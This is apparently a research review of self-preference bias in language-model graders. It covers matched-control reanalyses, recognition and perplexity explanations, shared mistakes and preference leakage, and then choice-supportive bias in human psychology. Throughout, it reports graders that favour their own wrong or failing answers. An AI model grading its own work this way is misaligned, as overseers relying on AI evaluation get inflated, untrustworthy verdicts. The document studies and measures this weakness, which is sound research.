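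The subtraction removes anything that depends only on the question, the grader or the opponent's answer. This fills the main gap in the MATH500 study by Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues, where Qwen2.5-72B always preferred its own wrong solution to Mistral-7B's correct one. In the rerun against Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions 99.6% of the vote and other models' wrong solutions 94.7%, so it apparently would have preferred almost any alternative to Mistral-7B's correct solutions. Authorship made a much larger difference against GPT-4o, where Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong solutions 40.6% of the vote and other models' wrong solutions 17.6%.

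### What remains after subtracting the control

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments: the MATH500 study, the panel study by Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, the reading-comprehension test from *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, and an experiment in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared summaries of news articles. The rerun covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons.

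On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. In 44% of the experiments, self-preference did not exceed the control, and about half of the original effects lost statistical significance.

The 10.4% is relative to H, the full rate at which graders vote for their own worse answers, and even a coin toss would give an H of 50%. Some published estimates of bias, such as the DBG score, had already subtracted a panel's verdict, so the 10.4% doesn't mean that nine tenths of every published estimate was false. The average also includes reductions of more than 100%. On one set of news summaries, GPT-3.5 went from a rate of 46.8% to an excess of −22.2 points. This counts as a reduction of 147%, which offsets the smaller reductions for graders that kept a good part of their effect. The excess in percentage points is easier to interpret.

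The control also changes which graders look worst. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own failing programs only 25.8% of the time, among the lowest rates of the eleven graders. But it chose other models' failing programs even less often, and the 10.3-point difference was the largest of any grader.

### The same grader on open-ended and verifiable tasks

Three graders appear in both the verifiable and the open-ended experiments, so comparing their results can show whether self-preference rises as answers become harder to check. The table gives each grader's excess in percentage points.

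| Grader | AlpacaEval | Translation | TruthfulQA | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 3.1 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 3.1 | 9.1 | −4.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.9 | 8.1 | 12.3 | −1.6 | −5.9 | 0.0 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B favoured their own losing answers on open-ended tasks but showed almost no such preference on tasks with an answer key. Llama's preference averaged 6.3 points on the three open-ended benchmarks and −1.1 on the three verifiable ones, while Gemma's averaged 14.4 and −2.5. Qwen2.5-7B showed a slightly stronger preference on verifiable tasks (8.8 points) than on open-ended ones (6.6 points).

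These figures support the hypothesis better than the ratios from IFEval, LiveCodeBench and HealthBench do, because the control answers are to the same questions. Hard questions would raise a grader's votes for the control answers as well as for its own wrong answers.

Qwen2.5-7B's small reversal depends on which benchmarks are included. The reading-comprehension test is also multiple-choice with an answer key, and Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of −6.5 points on it, while Llama-3.1-8B had −7.6. Including this test lowers Qwen2.5-7B's verifiable average to 5.0, slightly below its open-ended average.

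Most TruthfulQA questions have a true answer, and the dataset counts as open-ended here only because a panel of models decided which of two replies was more truthful. If it is moved to the verifiable group, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B still show more self-preference on open-ended tasks than on verifiable ones (5.0 points against 1.4 for Llama, and 15.5 against 1.2 for Gemma), though only AlpacaEval and translation remain in the open-ended group. Qwen2.5-7B's reversal becomes larger, at 4.0 points on open-ended tasks against 9.5 on verifiable ones when the reading test is excluded.

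Other Qwen2.5 models were tested on AlpacaEval against a single opponent, Llama-3.1-70B. The 3-billion-parameter model had an excess of −2.3 points on AlpacaEval and an average of 0.3 on the three verifiable benchmarks. The figures were 9.2 and 5.7 for the 14-billion model, and 11.9 and 10.0 for the 32-billion model. The larger Qwen2.5 models favoured their own answers more on both kinds of task, and the kind of task made little difference. The evidence for a rise in self-preference on open-ended tasks comes from one Llama model and one Gemma model, both small and from 2024.

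### Multiple choice, mathematics and news summaries

Whether a question has an answer key is clearly not the only thing that affects self-preference. Both MMLU and MATH500 have answer keys, yet seven of eleven graders kept a significant excess on MMLU, compared with two of eleven on MATH500. Llama-3.3-70B's excess was −3.8 points on MATH500 and 23.3 on MMLU, a bigger difference than any of the three graders in the table shows between its open-ended and verifiable averages.

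Roytburg and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models prefer certain ways of arguing, which then affects their verdicts on multiple-choice questions. Repeated error could also explain these verdicts, because a grader that still has a fact wrong will reject a substitute that gives a different wrong option. An error in a long calculation is less likely to recur when the grader gives its verdict without any working, as it did in these tests.

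The excess persisted on mathematics for the two largest Qwen models, at 12.4 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 20.0 for Qwen2.5-72B, but the 14-billion-parameter model had none. The 32B and 72B results rest on only 24 and 20 examples, respectively. For Qwen2.5-72B, the excess was positive against all six opponents with enough data, but it ranged from 4.9 to 38.8 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

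On news summaries, which are open-ended, the excess was −17.8 and −22.8 points for GPT-4 on the two datasets, and −22.2 and −19.8 points for GPT-3.5. If a lack of fixed answers were enough to produce self-preference, these four figures should have been positive. Neither model was a grader in the verifiable experiments, so the figures can't be compared with the same models' results on questions that have fixed answers.

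The substitutes may account for the negative results. For GPT-4, they came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-5.2, the reference, judged each substitute worse than the opponent's summary, but its verdicts didn't measure how much worse. If DeepSeek-V3's losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, GPT-4 was right to give them a larger share of the vote.

### How well the controls match

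The same weakness could produce a positive excess elsewhere. A losing answer on AlpacaEval can be almost as good as the winner or close to useless, whereas mathematics answers that fail the key are all wrong. Gemma-2-9B's excess of 22.9 points on AlpacaEval may partly reflect its own answers losing narrowly while the substitutes lost badly. The open-ended figures are therefore less reliable than the mathematics ones and could be too high or too low, and the within-grader comparison depends on them.

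Roytburg and colleagues reply that the substitutes match the graders' ability well. Across experiments, a grader's win rate correlated at 0.85 with the average win rate of the models that supplied its substitutes, and the two rates were close to equal. The method tends to produce this balance because a much stronger model seldom fails the same questions as the grader and so contributes few substitutes. Excluding substitutes from the grader's own family made little difference. But two models with equal win rates can write very different losing answers to the same question.

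A wrong substitute may also contain a different mistake from the grader's own answer. In the simple model, where the grader re-solves the question, a grader that repeats its mistake will approve its own answer and reject any answer with a different mistake. The control will then show a large excess of approvals for the grader's own answers, even though the grader would also have approved an answer from another source that contained the same mistake.

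The researchers tested for this by keeping only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the grader. Averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+, the excess was still 13.5 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. These three graders therefore responded to something besides the final answer, perhaps the reasoning or the style. In another check, they used only substitutes from the two models closest to the grader in overall accuracy.

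They describe both checks as consistent with the main results. That is fair for most graders, but the excess changed sign for three of the eleven in each check. The averages also differ from the main results even when all substitutes are included. For Qwen2.5-7B, the excess is 0.5 points in the robustness check, but the main results for the same three benchmarks average 8.8. These differences are a reason to put little weight on an excess of a few points for any single grader.

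On AlpacaEval, translation and TruthfulQA, the panel from the original study decided which answers had lost. Agreement beyond chance between pairs of its three members ranged from 0.60 to 0.68. Each member agreed more closely with the majority, at 0.77 to 0.84, but its own vote helped determine that majority. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may have its own biases, and recommend human labels and rubrics for later work.

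They also argue from the graders' uncertainty. For a vote with probability p, they calculate the entropy

H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 when the grader is evenly split and about 0.47 when it is 90% sure. Across experiments, the average entropy when graders judged their own losing answers correlated at 0.85 with the average when they judged substitutes. The researchers take this as a sign that difficulty, not authorship, drives the uncertainty. The measure cannot detect a change of preference, however, because H₂(p) equals H₂(1 − p). A grader that gave its own wrong answers 90% of the vote and every substitute 10% would have the same entropy in both cases.

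A better test would have other graders judge the same pairs, as in Żatuchin's matrix, to see whether they also prefer Gemma-2-9B's losing answers to the substitutes.

### Other baselines and newer graders

The choice of baseline can reverse a result for the same model on the same benchmark. On AlpacaEval, Yang and colleagues found a self-preference of −6.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B, while Roytburg and colleagues found +6.8. Yang and colleagues counted only verdicts that held in both answer orders, which Llama-3.1-8B seldom gave. It picked its own answer both times in 2.0% of pairs, and the designated answer both times in 8.0% of the baseline pairs. The paired test averages probabilities over the two orders, so it can detect a slight preference that never produces a consistent verdict.

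None of the graders in the rerun is newer than Llama 4 Scout. The closest open-ended evidence for 2026 models is the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues. Before any adjustment, GPT-5.5 marked its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models' on the seven-point scale and Claude Opus 4.7 marked its own 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 marked its own 0.67 lower. The average preference nearly disappeared after adjustment and the removal of two undiscriminating graders, which is consistent with the objection that poor grading can look like self-preference. The result is weak evidence about essays, because the models wrote no prose.

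*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) used a different control, a model that had not written the draft. Four models, none of them at the frontier, decided whether to accept corrections to their own drafts that a program had confirmed were good, and the control model made the same decision. The acceptance rates differed by −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). When models rejected a good correction to their own draft, 97% of the reasons they gave were supposed flaws in the correction. The study could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, which include most of the excesses that Roytburg and colleagues measured.

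In the medical rankings in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, every grader placed its own answers higher than the other graders did. Differences in answer quality cannot explain this, but the difficulty of the questions could, so the rankings do not rule out the objection. A grader might answer a hard question wrongly because of a mistaken belief, then rank that answer highly because it still holds the belief.

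In the same study, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing answers, yet marked them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other graders did. A strict grader can give every answer low marks and still rank its own first, so comparing marks between graders can miss a preference that appears in their rankings.

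## Why a model would favour its own text

The matched control removes much of the apparent self-preference, but some graders still favour their own answers. Researchers have proposed four explanations. A grader may recognise its own writing, favour any familiar text, or repeat a mistake it made when answering. Or the same training may have taught it both how to write and what to reward. Several of these could hold at once, but they imply different effects when criteria become vaguer.

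### Recognising its own writing

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on summaries of 2,000 news articles. A model saw two unsigned summaries of the same article, one its own and the other by a person or another model. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability the model assigned to its own summary. By "recognition" they mean only that a model picks out its own text more often than chance, not that it has a sense of self.

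GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also did better than chance overall, but Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. Given one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could distinguish between authors, and it nearly always answered that it had not written the text, even when it had.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using examples from 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better writing does not explain the stronger preference, since graders slightly preferred the summaries that the models wrote before fine-tuning. The researchers also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and found the same relationship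 between recognition and preference.

Something other than recognition could have changed both the recognition and preference scores. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 reversed its preference in 58% of pairs when the order changed, and Llama 2 did so in 89%. These reversals pull an average over both orders towards 50%. Any training that makes a model respond to the texts instead of their positions could therefore move both scores away from 50%. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established cause and had no independent measure of quality. With the matched control, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred other models' losing news summaries to their own.

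Later tests cast doubt on whether models recognise their own text. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote texts of about 100 and 500 words. Each model then picked the author of every text from a list of the ten. They were right 10% to 11% of the time, and guessing would have given 10%. For the longer texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked good writing with these families. GPT-5 rarely named itself as the author, and in one case its written reasoning was that GPT-5 had not been released yet.

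A model asked who wrote a text may be judging how good the text is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models asked to find their own answer chose the one they rated best. If models do this, what looks like recognition is a result of their preference for their own text, not the cause of it. Panickssery and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had improved the summaries, but this doesn't rule out that models used quality as a clue to authorship.

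Models may also have information about authorship that does not appear in their answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to separate the model's own news summaries from human ones. Because the comparison was with human text, the classifier might have been detecting machine writing in general. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that Ackerman and colleagues found a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3 8B Instruct that they could strengthen or weaken to make the model claim or deny authorship of any text. Changing what a model says about authorship does not necessarily change its grades.

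Recognition and grading errors are most closely linked on code. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight graders whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the false-pass ratio was 1.88 for programs that a grader correctly identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. The difference was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and IFEval (1.16 and 1.09). Here too the direction of cause is unclear, because a grader that mistakes a faulty program for a good one may be more likely to identify the program as its own. One could check this by testing whether graders also pass more of other models' faulty programs when they wrongly identify them as their own.

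If models favour their own text because they recognise it, recognition should have more effect on open-ended tasks. A page of prose gives more clues to its author than a number or an option letter, and no test result can contradict a generous mark. But a long program with comments and distinctive names also gives many clues, so self-preference wouldn't necessarily disappear on code.

### Favouring familiar text

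Familiarity requires no information about who wrote a text. Researchers usually measure it by *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds each successive word easy to predict. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three words of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity, which is the inverse of that root, is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. If the words of another writer's phrase have probabilities of 1/4, 1/10 and 1/25, the product is 1/1000 and the perplexity is 10.

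A model writes by drawing words from these same probabilities, so most of the words it produces are ones it finds likely. Another author's choices follow different probabilities. For long texts, the logarithm of a model's perplexity is on average

log perplexity = H(author) + D(author, model)

where H is how unpredictable the author's writing is in itself, and D is the extra surprise that comes from the mismatch between author and model. For the model's own text, D is zero. That usually makes its own text the easiest to predict, but an author who writes very plainly can have such a low H that the model finds that author's text more predictable still.

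*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) tested eight graders, all from 2023, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people chose between two models' replies. GPT-4 had the largest bias. When people preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other model's reply, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap probably overstates the bias, because people preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, and some of the 278 votes against it may have been close calls or careless.

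To test the effect of familiarity, the researchers grouped pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity and compared the grader's choices with people's in each group. Four of the six graders in this test (two Vicuna models, Koala and an OpenAssistant model) favoured the lower-perplexity reply more strongly than people did. They chose it about as often whether they or another model had written it. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also favoured low perplexity more than people did.

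Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference is a preference for familiar text. But their evidence has a large gap, because GPT-4 had the strongest bias of the graders and they could not obtain its perplexities, which they used to measure familiarity. The OpenAssistant model is also a counterexample, because it slightly underrated its own replies even though it favoured familiar text and its own replies were more familiar to it than others' were.

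Later studies suggest that familiarity explains only part of graders' preferences. For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained for grading, *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which would account for 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At equal perplexity, the grader still favoured English answers over Chinese ones. Pombal and colleagues examined the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each of nine open-weight graders. The false-pass ratio in that quarter was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench (95% interval 1.10–2.61), 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. A grader's own outputs may still have been the most familiar within that quarter, but familiarity seems unlikely to explain all of the self-preference on code.

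Chae and colleagues use their story-ingredient experiment to argue against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. The models' choices of ingredients were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify which of ten models had made a selection 50.7% of the time, yet the graders did not favour their own selections after adjustment for quality. But every selection consisted of sentences from the same list in shuffled order, so perplexity may have varied little. The result is therefore better evidence that distinctive content alone does not produce self-preference than evidence about familiar wording.

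If graders favour familiar text, they should show more self-preference on open-ended tasks, where a slight bias towards predictable text can decide a close comparison. On verifiable tasks, this bias should matter little when the grader can find the error, and more when it is guessing.

### Repeating the same mistake

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Python's `list.sort()` returns the sorted list, when it actually reorders the existing list and returns nothing. The model writes a program that relies on this mistake, and when it later grades the program, it finds nothing wrong. It also grades another model's program and notices that a loop stops one step early. The grader would have missed the first mistake whoever had made it, but because the mistake was in its own program, it seems to favour itself.

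Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether graders favour models that make similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity compares how often two models give the same answer to multiple-choice questions with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

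If two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly, by chance they will both be right on 36% and choose the same wrong option on another 5%, for a total chance agreement of 41%. If they in fact agree on 65%, their similarity is (0.65 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.4. Two models that are often wrong in different ways score low, because wrong answers count as agreement only when they are identical. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

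Nine graders from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral lines marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the answer key. The correlation between a grader's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking averaged 0.84. Much of this reflects accuracy, since capable graders resemble capable models. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

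Goel and colleagues point out that these correlations do not establish cause. The adjustment for accuracy is also imperfect, because they measured accuracy with multiple-choice questions but had the graders mark free-text answers. Still, graders were more generous to models that shared their mistakes, even though all the questions had right answers. If shared mistakes cause this generosity, graders should also favour their own answers on checkable tasks, because a model's mistakes match its own most closely.

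Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If that continues, self-preference measured against other strong models could shrink without graders getting better at spotting their own errors, because they would overlook the other models' errors just as readily.

Models' blind spots may be more individual on code. Pombal and colleagues measured agreement beyond chance among five graders on the criteria that every generator had failed, where agreement means shared mistakes. It was 0.31 on IFEval but 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. A grader whose blind spots differ from those of other models will catch their errors and miss its own, as GPT-5 did.

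Self-preference also rose with program length on LiveCodeBench, where the false-pass ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the graders' own programs and 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and IFEval showed no clear trend. Long programs are harder to check by reading, so the LiveCodeBench result fits the idea that self-preference depends on whether the grader can check the answer, though longer programs probably also solve harder problems.

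If graders favour their own answers because they repeat the same errors when grading, self-preference should appear wherever a question has a right answer that the grader cannot verify independently. Giving the grader the test results should remove most of this preference. In an essay, repeated errors should affect how the grader judges factual claims, but not how it judges tone or originality. Repeated error cannot be the whole explanation even on verifiable tasks, because three large graders still favoured their own wrong answers over substitutes that reached the same wrong answer.

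### Learning to write and to grade from the same training

A model learns in training what a good answer looks like, and it may apply that standard both when it writes and when it grades. In an example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 explained that it could not see physical objects before giving its list. People preferred GPT-3.5's reply, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Neither list was wrong, but GPT-4 seems to have learned that a good answer includes such a caveat.

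The experiments in *Preference Leakage* used training to pass one model's habits to another. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, so that "students" built from the same base model differed only in their teacher. They compared two students at a time on open-ended prompts, using each student's teacher in turn as the grader.

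The preference leakage score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher grades with its average win rate across both teachers. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o grades and 40% when Gemini grades, its average is 50%, and its win rate with GPT-4o grading is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%, above that average. The score is the mean of this percentage for the two students.

| Teachers compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
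|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both large scores involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 barely differed in how they graded each other's students, perhaps because they favour similar styles. Each teacher therefore favours a style that its student has learned, and another grader with similar preferences may favour that style just as much.

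The favouritism was weaker when the grader was less closely related to the teacher. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% when the teachers graded, 8.9% when closely related models such as GPT-4 Turbo did, and 2.8% when older relatives such as GPT-3.5 did. The favouritism also depended on how the student learned. Training the student on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, instead of on answers the teacher wrote, gave a score of 5.2%. Showing the student four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without training it on them, gave −2.7%.

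Recognition does not explain why the teacher models favoured their students. The teachers did no better than guessing when asked to identify their students' text, although a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. Recognition is also unlikely to explain the favouritism that Awuni and colleagues found towards models of the same family, since no grader in that study saw its own answers.

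Style accounts for part of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and for Llama and Gemini from 18.8% to 14.6%. Removing the formatting had a similar effect, while changing individual words had less. The rewriting also added some of the rewriter's style to every answer, so the experiment can't cleanly separate these features. The remaining effect could be a preference for certain content, such as caveats, or for certain ways of organising an answer.

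If shared training causes self-preference, graders should favour their own answers more on open-ended tasks, where the verdict depends on taste. The smaller leakage on mathematical questions is consistent with this. On verifiable tasks, learned taste should matter mainly when both answers are right or both are wrong, as with Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for documented code.

### Which explanations predict more leniency on vague criteria

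Recognition, familiarity and learned taste would act roughly like a bonus that a grader adds to its own answer. In the choice model behind the DBG score, a bonus of 0.4 raises the chance that a grader picks its own answer from 50% to 60% when the criteria are so vague that neither answer looks better. When its own answer is clearly worse, the same bonus might raise the chance only from 4.7% to 6.9%.

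The same bonus therefore has a larger effect in percentage points when the criteria are vague, but a smaller effect as a ratio (1.20, compared with 1.46 in the clear case). So some of the high ratios on LiveCodeBench could come from graders that are no more biased on code than on medical replies.

GPT-5's results need a different explanation, because its gap was larger on code in percentage points too. The bonus would have to be about 3.5 on LiveCodeBench and 0.5 on HealthBench to match its false-pass rates, and harder-to-spot mistakes explain only part of that difference. Of the four explanations, only repeated error predicts this pattern. Repeated error may be the main cause for GPT-5 on code, and taste or familiarity may be the main cause for Gemma-2-9B, which favoured its own losing answers on open-ended tasks but not on verifiable ones.

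An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the mistake and the style independently. Researchers would collect failed programs written by the grader and by another model, then have a third model rewrite each program in both styles while preserving its mistake. They would rerun the tests to confirm that each rewritten program still fails in the same way. They would then have the grader mark all four combinations of mistake and style and, in a separate conversation, ask it whether it wrote each program.

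| Explanation | Grader's mistake in the other model's style | Other model's mistake in the grader's style |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Lenient only if the grader takes the text for its own | Lenient only if the grader takes the text for its own |
| Familiarity | Not lenient | Lenient, in proportion to the fall in perplexity |
| Repeated error | Lenient | Not lenient |
| Shared training | Lenient only if the favoured features survive rewriting | Lenient, as are other graders with similar training |

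Separating familiarity from learned taste would also require pairs of texts that have equal perplexity but differ in a trained habit, such as GPT-4's opening caveat. The same grader would have to mark medical replies or essays prepared in the same way, and people would have to confirm that each fault had survived the rewriting. Confirming this would be harder than with code, because an essay's style can itself be the fault.

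## Choice-supportive bias in people

*Choice-supportive bias* is the tendency to judge an option more favourably because one has chosen it. It is hard to measure because people usually choose what they already like. Researchers who study AI graders face the same difficulty, as a strong model often prefers its own answer because that answer is better.

### Four biases that are easy to confuse

Suppose Nadia views a flat on Hill Street and another on Mill Lane, and rents the one on Hill Street. If she then thinks better of it simply because she picked it, she shows choice-supportive bias. The bias can also affect her memory, so that she recalls the Hill Street flat as having a sunny kitchen, when that kitchen was in the Mill Lane flat.

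Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to read unclear evidence as supporting it. The person doesn't need to have made a choice. Before she rents anything, Nadia may believe that Hill Street is quiet, visit only on a Sunday morning and dismiss a passing siren as an exception.

Escalation of commitment means investing more in a failing course of action because of what one has already invested. When the heating fails for the third time, Nadia pays for another repair instead of moving out because she has already spent so much on the heating. She may do this even if she thinks the flat is dreadful.

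Overconfidence means being more certain than one's record justifies. Nadia says she is 95% sure that Hill Street is cheaper to heat, but she is right about such things only 70% of the time. She could be just as overconfident about a flat she never considered renting.

The distinguishing feature of choice-supportive bias is that Nadia would think less of the same flat if she had not picked it herself. Experimenters can therefore test for the bias by comparing people who choose an option with people who are given one.

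### Remembering the chosen option as better

In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) had students choose between two imaginary job candidates, blind dates or roommates. Each option had good and bad features. One roommate, for instance, was good at resolving conflicts but got very drunk at parties. After 5 to 45 minutes of other tasks, the students saw the features again, mixed with new ones, and said whether each had belonged to the first option, the second or neither.

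For options A and B, the researchers calculated how far each student's answers favoured A:

score for A = (share of good features assigned to A + share of bad features assigned to B) − (share of bad features assigned to A + share of good features assigned to B)

A student who assigns 60% of the good features and 40% of the bad ones to A, and the rest to B, has a score of (0.6 + 0.6) − (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. The researchers then converted the scores to standard deviations from the average for that scenario, and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B. If choices were unrelated to memory, the average would be zero. A positive average means students, on average, remembered their chosen option more favourably.

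| Scenario | Students | All features | Good features | Bad features | New features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 142 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Blind dates | 75 | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Roommates, first group | 77 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Roommates, second group | 172 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Roommates, crossing one out | 207 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

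All five overall scores are larger than chance would readily explain. The bias was stronger for good features, which the students also remembered less well. Mather and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when people remember little, because they then rely on inferences such as "I chose this roommate, so the good feature was probably theirs." The choices were imaginary, so this inference apparently does not require strong feelings about the outcome.

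The new features help to show when the bias arises, because the students had not seen them while choosing. Three of the five groups clearly assigned these features in favour of the chosen option, and greater attention to that option during the choice cannot explain this. But the students had chosen freely, so they presumably liked their chosen roommate more from the start. This liking could have shaped their memories even if the act of choosing had no effect.

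In *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, Benney and Henkel (2006) therefore assigned options to some participants. Those who believed the assignment was random showed no memory bias, but those who believed somebody had used their personality profile to select the option in their best interest showed the same kind of bias as people who chose freely. Believing that an option is better may therefore matter more than having chosen it. In *Choice-supportive source monitoring*, Mather and Johnson (2000) also found the bias in adults aged 64 to 83, whether they had reviewed their decisions beforehand or done something unrelated.

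In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather (2007) separated what people had chosen from what they believed they had chosen. Eighty students made five choices, including choices between cars and between summer internships, and took a surprise memory test two days later. Fifty of them misremembered at least one choice. In those cases, they assigned more of the good features to the option they wrongly believed they had chosen and more of the bad ones to the option they believed they had rejected.

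This first experiment has another possible explanation. A student who mistakenly remembers the black car as having most of the good features may conclude that they must have chosen it. In a second experiment, Henkel and Mather controlled what participants believed they had chosen by falsely "reminding" some of them that they had chosen an option they had rejected. These participants' memories then favoured that option, and the features that fitted the false belief seemed more vivid to them. The label "your own selection" had a similar effect on language models' marks in the story-ingredient experiment.

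*Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) sorts such errors into four types. *Misattribution* gives a feature to the wrong option, as when Nadia remembers the sunny kitchen as being at Hill Street. *Fact distortion* changes a detail, such as remembering a rent of £900 as £850. A *false memory* adds something that neither flat had, such as a balcony. *Selective forgetting* removes something inconvenient, such as the damp in the bathroom.

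### Rating the chosen option higher

An AI grader usually has the answer in front of it, so experiments on how people rate their choices are a closer parallel than experiments on memory. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the standard design, the free-choice experiment, in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls, a change psychologists call spreading.

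Spreading has two well-known explanations. According to cognitive dissonance theory, giving up the good points of one option and accepting the bad points of the other creates discomfort, which people reduce by changing their opinions. According to self-perception theory, people work out what they like partly by observing what they do, so they take their own choice as evidence.

Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that spreading can occur even if nobody's opinion changes. Ratings are imprecise, and a later choice reveals something about a person's preferences that the first rating missed.

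Suppose 100 people each rate two posters 6 out of 10, but each person's true liking is 7 for one poster and 5 for the other. 80 people pick the poster they like better, and 20 pick the other one by mistake. If their second ratings match their true liking on average, the chosen posters will average (80 × 7 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 6.6 and the rejected ones 5.4. The average ratings now differ by 1.2 points, although no one's liking for either poster has changed.

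The same error can affect experiments that measure a second choice instead of a second rating. In a 2007 experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom, four-year-olds chose between two of three equally rated items, and then between the rejected item and the third. They took the rejected item only 37% of the time, which looked like a fall from 50%. But children with fixed preferences would take it about 33% of the time, if all six possible orders of preference were equally likely at the start. Suppose a child chooses A over B, and then chooses between B and C. Three orders fit the first choice: ABC, ACB and CAB. C comes before B in two of them.

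To measure this effect, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half of the students made this choice before the second ranking, as in the standard experiment, and the others made it afterwards. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group and by 1.75 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second group had not yet chosen when they reranked the prints, so their choice could not have caused the change. Like the matched control for graders, this group shows how much apparent bias would occur anyway.

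In a second study, 100 students made a single choice that determined which print they would receive. The spreading was 1.94 places for students who chose after the first ranking and before the second, and 0.94 for those who chose after both. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). About half of the spreading in this study, and four fifths in the first, therefore appeared without influence from the choice.

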